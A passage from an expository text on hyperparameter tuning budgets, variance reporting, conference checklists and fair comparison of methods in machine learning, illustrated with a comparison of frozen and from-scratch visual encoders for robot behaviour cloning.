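The frozen encoder is the better choice for anyone who can try at most five settings, but the from-scratch network is better for anyone who can try more. A paper that reported only the best results, 62% for the frozen encoder and 75% for the from-scratch network, would hide the frozen encoder's advantage at small tuning budgets.

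Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. It effectively draws settings with repeats, so a draw of five may contain only three or four different ones. They recommend averaging over all sets of $n$ different settings instead. With $B$ scores in ascending order $v_{(1)}, \ldots, v_{(B)}$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{U}_n = \sum_{j=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, v_{(j)}$$

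In the example, the correction raises the from-scratch network's expected best score after five settings from 60.3% to 65.0%, so it overtakes the frozen encoder one setting earlier. Tang and colleagues found a similar error in simulations based on real tuning results for two text classifiers. With 25 settings per method, the original formula on average ranked the wrong classifier first for budgets of 20 to 25. They also showed that bootstrap intervals for the expected best score are unreliable. With 50 settings per method and a budget of 20, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

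The correction removes the bias, but the result of any single search still depends on luck. If one setting in five is good, another researcher who tries ten at random has an 11% chance of finding none.

### Budgets that reverse a conclusion

In a case study on text instead of images, Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing words for a classifier: simple word vectors, a frozen pre-trained text encoder called ELMo, and a fine-tuned ELMo. They tried 50 random settings for each. The simple vectors did best for searches of under two hours, frozen ELMo for searches of about six hours to a day, and fine-tuned ELMo for much longer ones, such as ten days. An earlier study's recommendation to freeze was therefore right only for a certain budget.

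It also matters whether the tuning budget is measured in settings or training time. In another case study, logistic regression beat a convolutional network when each was tuned over up to about ten settings, and lost after that. But training took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the network on a graphics processor, so the same number of settings gave the network 25 times as much training time. The difference can be even larger for robot policies. On the Adroit tasks, a behaviour-cloning iteration was 88 times faster with stored features than with a from-scratch network, so dozens of settings could be tried for a frozen encoder in the time it takes to try one for the from-scratch network.

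Papers can also fail to mention a large search. One paper introduced a question-answering model without describing its search, and Dodge and colleagues estimated that matching the model's published score by random search would take 55 settings and 18 days on a graphics processor.

They argue that a win is fair when the winning method had the smaller tuning budget, since more tuning would only widen its lead. If the winner had the larger budget, the cause could be the method, the tuning or both. They add that no simple rule makes a comparison fair, because years of experience with a familiar method may have narrowed the range of settings worth trying. In visuomotor learning, such experience helps small convolutional networks, whose settings reinforcement learning researchers have refined for years.

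### Choosing settings and then testing again

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend separating the hyperparameter search from the final comparison. Researchers first run each setting several times and pick the best. If the best setting is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it, so they extend the range and search again. They then rerun the chosen setting and report only the new results. Under this procedure, Arnold and Sha would have extended the range in their fine-tuning experiment on indoor navigation, because the best learning rate was the smallest value in the grid.

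The new runs are needed because a setting may have scored best partly by luck. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms, retested winning programs on nine tasks. The new scores were lower than the selection scores on seven tasks and higher on two. The drops were small, at most 0.071 on its fitness scale, but a difference of that size could decide a comparison between close rivals.

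Patterson and colleagues also advise giving all agents the same number of environment steps rather than the same number of episodes. In their example, a model-based agent might explore for 9,999 steps in its first episode while a model-free agent finds the goal in 100. By the second episode, the model-based agent would appear to learn faster, though it had used about 100 times as much data.

Experiments with few runs can miss rare failures. On a small simulated task, about 5% of runs of DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed badly. A set of ten runs has a 60% chance of including no such failure, which would make the algorithm look better and more consistent than it is. Patterson and colleagues therefore suggest a tolerance interval, a range that should contain a stated share of agents, such as 90%. This shows the spread between agents, which an engineer deploying a single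 trained policy needs to know. A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show this spread, because it keeps shrinking as runs are added.

### What audits have counted

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing. None contained everything on their list.

| Information in the paper | Share of 50 papers |
|---|---|
| Division of the data into training and test sets | 92% |
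| Best hyperparameters | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
| Computing hardware | 18% |
| Running time | 14% |
| How the search chose settings | 14% |
| Spread of scores | 10% |
| Number of settings tried | 10% |
| Range searched | 8% |

Most papers reported the winning settings, but few described the search that found them. Because the sample is small, the 10% share that reported the number of settings tried has a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%. A larger survey by Gundersen and Kjensmo covered 400 papers from two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. None of those papers documented every variable needed to reproduce the results, according to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026).

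More recent figures come from machine learning on graphs, which represent linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 36.4% of papers gave standard deviations in 2017 and roughly 80% have done so since 2022. A paper counted if more than 30% of its results had one. This is a generous test, and it doesn't depend on how many runs were used to calculate each standard deviation.

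Jordan and colleagues examined 144 reinforcement learning papers from the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2022, after excluding theoretical work. Of these, 131 (91%) compared the performance of methods, 73 (51%) varied components or settings, and 51 (35%) tested how an algorithm works. They did not count seeds, intervals, compute or tuning. They describe one, three or five seeds as common in highly cited work, but support this with examples rather than a count. The figures for language and graphs may not apply to reinforcement learning, because its runs often vary more and take longer to repeat.

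### Green AI and conference checklists

Schwartz, Dodge, Smith and Etzioni (2019), in *Green AI*, ask researchers to report the computing cost of their results and to value efficiency alongside accuracy. They express the cost of a result $R$ as

$$Cost(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

where $E$ is the cost of processing one example, $D$ is the size of the training set and $H$ is the number of hyperparameter experiments. A search over 50 settings therefore counts as 50 times the cost of a single run. They favour FLOPs as the unit because the count doesn't depend on the hardware, although FLOPs can rank robot policies differently from seconds or joules.

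Conferences have since made disclosure part of submitting a paper. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist, and the organisers reject papers without one before review. NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist Guidelines* contain 16 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or not applicable and a short justification if they wish. Three of the questions bear directly on comparisons of methods:

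- **Settings.** Authors should give the training details, including how they chose the hyperparameters.
- **Uncertainty.** They should provide error bars or significance tests for the main claims, and explain what variation the bars cover and whether they are standard deviations or standard errors.
- **Compute.** They should name the type of processor, give the compute for each run and in total, and disclose whether the whole project used more, for example in failed experiments.

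The NeurIPS checklist has no question about how many settings were tried, so a paper can satisfy it without giving readers enough information to judge whether the methods were tuned equally. A conference checklist reproduced in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) requires the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for language-processing conferences, based its checklist partly on the one in *Show Your Work*. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tuning baselines by the same procedure as the proposed method, which the NeurIPS checklist also doesn't cover.

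### Whether checklists changed practice

Graph papers began to report standard deviations more often during the same period that checklists spread. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2018, made it compulsory for 2019 submissions, and adopted the current type in 2021. But other influences, such as well-known papers on unreliable results, could have had the same effect. Separating them would require comparing conferences that adopted a checklist with similar ones that did not. The share of graph papers that report standard deviations has stayed at about 80% since 2022.

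A completed checklist doesn't prove that the experiments took place as described. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* argues that someone who invented their results could fill one in just as easily. An automated assistant tested at NeurIPS 2024 could check whether a paper claimed error bars, but not whether they came from real runs. Such a check would pass the implausible margin of ±0.0 for fine-tuned PVR over five training seeds.

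Individual checklist answers can still give readers information that they might not have found in a paper without a checklist. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) answers yes to the question about uncertainty and specifies ten seeds and 99% intervals. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) answers no to the question about compute because the cluster kept no record, but estimates that the experiments would take less than 24 hours on a modern graphics processor.

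### The cost to small laboratories

If reviewers insisted on rigorous benchmarking, only rich laboratories could publish comparisons of large agents. Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals on general benchmarks would take at least 20 to 50 times as much compute as running the usual handful of seeds. They consider rigorous benchmarking impractical unless a laboratory has thousands of processor cores and each run lasts only minutes.

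One reply is that disclosure takes almost no extra work. Dodge and colleagues ask researchers only to report the experiments they have already run. Disclosure may even help small laboratories. If a paper reports that its method needed 50 settings to win, a team that can try only five knows that the published score isn't a realistic target. A small team that beats a heavily tuned rival can also show that its result is stronger than the scores alone suggest.

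NeurIPS also accepts a "no" on its checklist if the paper gives a good reason, such as that error bars would take too much compute. This protects small laboratories, but large projects can use the same exemption. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains AI research agents, says its budget did not allow repeated full training runs and that this is common for large-scale agent training. The most expensive experiments can therefore have the weakest evidence of repeatability.

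Jordan and colleagues suggest adjusting the claim to the budget, so that researchers who can do only a few runs present a benchmark result as an example of what may happen. This is reasonable for research, but an engineer choosing between two encoders still needs a ranking. A moderate number of runs may be enough to rank them if the gap is large. In *CRAX*, ten seeds narrowed the 95% interval to about 5% of the mean on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

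### A reporting sheet for one comparison

The behaviour-cloning study by Hansen and colleagues contains more of this information than most papers in the EMNLP audit. The table below shows its measurements. Success rates are averages over the two Adroit tasks, and returns are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | From scratch with random shifts | Frozen encoders | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data | 100 demonstrations per task | The same 100 | Nothing |
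| Success, Adroit | 63.1 ± 6.4% | 64.0 ± 2.8% (R3M) | Meaning of the margins, number of test episodes |
| Training seeds | 5 | 5 | Nothing |
| Training time, Adroit | 0.263 seconds per iteration | 0.003 (fastest of three) | Which encoder, batch size, hardware |
| Running time, Adroit | 1.61 seconds per episode | 2.66 (fastest of three) | Which encoder, hardware |
| Return with random colours, DMControl | 53.1 ± 1.6 (colour jitter added) | 37.2 ± 0.9 (best of three) | Robustness on Adroit |
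| Return with video background, DMControl | 33.0 ± 3.2 (colour jitter added) | 9.2 ± 5.8 (best of three) | Robustness on Adroit |
| Pre-training cost | None | Blank | The whole entry |
| Tuning budget | No new search | No new search | Searches behind the inherited settings |

The strength of the evidence for a near-tie in success depends on what the undefined margins mean. If ±6.4 is a standard deviation across the five seeds, the 95% interval for the from-scratch network's mean runs from 55% to 71%. If it is a standard error, the interval runs from 45% to 81%. R3M's 64.0% lies inside both intervals, so the data show no clear winner in either case, but the wider interval is also consistent with a large advantage for either method. The missing number of test episodes matters because each score averages a run's three best tests, and with fewer episodes per test, luck has more influence on which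 tests score best.

Without the batch size and hardware, readers can't convert seconds per iteration into the hours a full run would take on their own machine. The ratio between the two methods is more useful, provided both ran on the same hardware. Because the encoder is unnamed, readers also can't be sure that one frozen model offers both R3M's success rate and the fastest training.

The robustness rows describe a different from-scratch network from the other rows, one also trained with colour jitter. Hansen and colleagues give no Adroit score for that network, so the sheet doesn't show whether a single policy would achieve both 63% success and the better robustness.

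Because the pre-training entry is blank, we can't draw any conclusion about total compute. The tuning entry is also blank, which has wider consequences. Both methods kept settings from earlier work, but we don't know how many settings that work tried, so the ranking of the two methods could reverse at a different tuning budget. Someone with a new robot also can't tell how long they would need to tune either method.

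### Comparing methods without an overall score

A method is dominated if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If higher values are better and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the results of methods A and B on measure $k$, then B dominates A when

$$b_k \ge a_k \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad b_k > a_k \text{ for at least one } k$$

Anyone who cares only about these measures has no reason to choose a dominated method. Neither approach on the sheet dominates the other. Success is about equal, and the frozen encoders train faster, but the from-scratch networks run faster and are more robust to both visual changes.

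Some versions in the same study do appear to be worse than an alternative in some respects and better in none. MVP fine-tuned without random shifts succeeded in 18.7% of Adroit episodes, compared with 44.0% for frozen MVP. Fine-tuning also takes more computation, and the finished policies run at the same speed. This conclusion is provisional because Hansen and colleagues did not report how well the fine-tuned version handles visual changes.

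R3M's 0.9-point lead should count as a tie, because otherwise luck alone could keep a method from being dominated. Dominance also becomes less likely as more measures are added. If two methods are equally likely to win each of six unrelated measures, the chance that one of them wins all six is only 1 in 32. Researchers should therefore choose the measures before they see the results. Otherwise, they can add one more measure to keep almost any method from being dominated.

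When neither method dominates the other, the choice depends on the job. If a policy must finish an Adroit episode within two seconds on the same hardware, an engineer can rule out the frozen encoders, which take 2.66 seconds. An engineer who plans to train hundreds of policies from stored demonstrations may accept slower episodes in exchange for faster training.

In an overall score, the weights would determine this choice. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two speed ratios. The frozen encoder trains 88 times faster and runs 1.65 times slower, so it scores higher unless running time has at least about nine times the weight of training time. The same problem arises when a benchmark averages over tasks. Jordan and colleagues tested a scheme that sets the weights so that no algorithm can come first through a favourable weighting alone. But the scheme widened the average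 confidence interval with 100 seeds from about 0.150 to 0.183.
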